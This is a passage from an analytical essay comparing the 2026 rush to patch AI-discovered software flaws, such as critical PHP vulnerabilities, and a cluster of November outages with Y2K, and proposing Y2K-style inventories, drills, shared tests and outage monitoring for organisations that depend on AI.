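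The largest coordinated repair so far involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (McHugh and Burrows, 2026) reports that OpenAI led a coalition that worked on the problem for two months. On 21 October the PHP Foundation released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. The FBI told operators to take their sites offline if they could not update immediately. Japan took parts of some government websites offline as a precaution, and Britain warned that some limited services might go offline too. Finland was still restoring missing content to its government website the next day.

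This resembled Y2K in that the fault and the repair were known and a great many owners acted at once. The main difference was that there were attackers, and a security patch shows them where the flaw is. Publishing a date repair in 1999 did not help anyone cause a failure. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the time from discovery to attack at hours. The coalition therefore had to prepare in private, and most site owners had only hours to act, while companies before 2000 had years.

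### What caused the November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, several large organizations had computer failures. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch the flaws that AI was finding, and Hochstein notes that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency gave Congress a similar explanation. The organizations' own accounts support this explanation in only one case.

| Date | Organization | Stated cause | Explicit link to security patches |
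|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden Windows defect | No |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Overloaded network after work on a router | No |
| 13 November | Workday, a payroll service | Backup site wrote to live databases | No |
| 13 November | Anthropic | None found | No |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None found | No |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own systems | No |
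| 17 November | NSA | Patch for PHP flaws | Yes |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | No |
| 17 November | Marriott | None found | No |

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the outage. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams chat had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's systems could normally have handled this load, but a defect made heavily loaded servers stop responding. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the company had encountered the bug before. The failure also affected Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so users can lose an AI service even when nothing is wrong with its model.

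The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes a "technical problem" that began at about 3:30 p.m. and led the agency to halt flights across the country. Hochstein reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had swamped its network, and that investigators suspected a new router in Arkansas. *Router incompatibility blamed as cause of nationwide ground stoppage* (Gunn, 2026) reports that the contractor later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

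Microsoft's maintenance or Apple's update could have included security patches, though neither company mentioned any when it stated the cause. Executives who testified to Congress may know more than is in the public statements. They also had a reason to blame a national emergency rather than their own maintenance.

The timing is weak evidence of a common cause. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received 6.4 million US reports in the week, four times the usual number. But Microsoft alone accounted for nearly 3.9 million. Downdetector counted four large outages that week and usually sees slightly more than one. If large outages occurred independently at an average of 1.1 a week, a week with four or more would still happen about once a year. At least three weeks in the past year had that many, so some clustering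 is possible. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, called the week "a bit of a coincidence".

Even if hurried patches caused several of the outages, patching quickly could still have been the right decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that patching at once carries a 2% chance of an outage costing $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. Testing the patch for a week cuts that chance to 0.2% but leaves a 3% chance of a break-in costing $5 million, so the expected loss is $152,000. A sensible company would then patch at once and accept more outages. Y2K teams rarely faced this choice, because delaying a repair to test it did not give attackers more time to break in.

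### Two opposite uses of the Y2K comparison

In April, Dash compared the flood of flaws to a Y2K with no known date and no list of affected systems. Dash blames the missing list partly on how people now write software. Developers assemble products from code they find online, and each assumes somebody else has checked it. A single flaw can therefore appear in thousands of products whose owners have never heard of the flawed component.

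The comparison has held up well for the flood of flaws as a whole, but it fits less well once a particular flaw is public. After 21 October, every website owner could check whether a site ran PHP, and the deadline for fixing it was effectively that day. Dash also doubted that the US government would coordinate a competent response. It did try, with Gold Eagle, but the skepticism Geller reports suggests that the doubt was reasonable.

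Dash credits technical experts with protecting everyone from the worst of Y2K. That is fair for banks and other large organizations, but too strong for the many small ones that did little to prepare and had no serious trouble.

Other people use Y2K to suggest that fears about AI are exaggerated, as in the title of Smith (2026), *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. Some evidence from the software repairs supports a calmer view. In November, Torvalds saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked. By the day after the PHP flaws were fixed, Japan's government had received no reports of damage from attacks on them. OpenAI said AI had apparently found the flaws before any attacker did.

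But a lack of attacks just after an urgent repair is as hard to interpret as the quiet night of the rollover. The strongest evidence against the Y2K spending came from places that had made few repairs. The equivalent here would be to compare websites that patched PHP on the first day with similar ones that waited a month. If the late ones had no more break-ins than the early ones, the emergency was probably overstated. We would still learn little about AI providers failing, models sharing errors or people losing control, because the comparison concerns flaws in ordinary software.

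### Which Y2K tools would still work

The inventories used in Y2K remediation transfer well to AI. A hospital that lists the AI model behind each tool it buys can see when its transcription and scheduling tools use the same model and would fail together. It would have to ask its vendors, and ask again whenever they switch models. The hospital could also use the list to see which decisions depend on one model's judgment, and add a column for whether anyone still checks them. For security flaws, the Cloud Security Alliance advises organizations to track their few most important systems and what those depend on.

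Ranking uses of AI by risk matters as much as listing them. According to the National Academies, because the Air Force refused to accept any Y2K risk, its managers checked sprinklers, refrigerators and a Toyota Land Cruiser. A company that treated every use of AI as equally dangerous would waste money in the same way.

Drills are probably the most useful way to prepare for losing a provider. The Air Force already had plans for continuing its work during a disruption, but units rarely reviewed them, and some could not find theirs when researchers visited. Most of the plans called for returning to pen and paper. An AI customer with a similar plan should cut off the provider for a day and see whether the work gets done. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends rehearsing several serious incidents in the same week, which would also reveal whether two departments are counting on the same few engineers.

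A drill can also warn early that people are losing control. Once a year, the bank that automated its loans could ask its remaining staff to decide 200 applications without AI. If they finish all 200 in a week one year and only 120 the next, the bank is losing the ability to take the work back, and it can hire or retrain people before that ability is gone. The drill measures only one part of human control, but it lets managers track a slow change.

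Shared tests work best where people know the right answer in advance, as brokers did in their 1999 industry test. AI customers could pool such questions and publish which models fail on the same questions. They could then use Chen's limit to help decide whether a second model is worth buying. If the best model is right 90% of the time and all the available models fail together on 5% of questions, no way of choosing among their answers can raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Developers might train their models on published questions, so the testers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

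Testing AI tools separately would not be enough to prevent correlated failure. In a two-day exercise at Keesler Air Force Base in May 1999, systems that counted as compliant, including commercial software, still had date problems. AI tools that pass their own tests could likewise fail when one acts on another's output.

Legal protection for disclosure, like that in the 1998 Act, could help with outages. Microsoft's full report went to its customers, and Hochstein found no public report from Workday. A company might explain more if its explanation could not easily be used as evidence against it. Security flaws need a different rule because publishing them too early helps attackers. The PHP coalition's approach of repairing in private and then publishing is a better model for those flaws and for any text that can mislead many AI systems at once.

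Status reporting would need the biggest changes. Gioino points out that no US agency publishes a running count of outages, and Downdetector counts complaints without identifying what caused the outages. A center like the one that monitored the Y2K rollover could collect causes from companies in confidence and identify when several outages shared a cause. It would have to be permanent, because there is no date after which it could close.

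A similar center for AI would also miss shared errors if it assumed, as the 1999 center did, that a sector was working unless someone reported a problem. Banks that all rejected the same good borrowers would have nothing to report. To find such errors, organizations would have to check a sample of their AI decisions against what later happened, much as a routine audit seems to have exposed the wrong blood test results in Sheffield.
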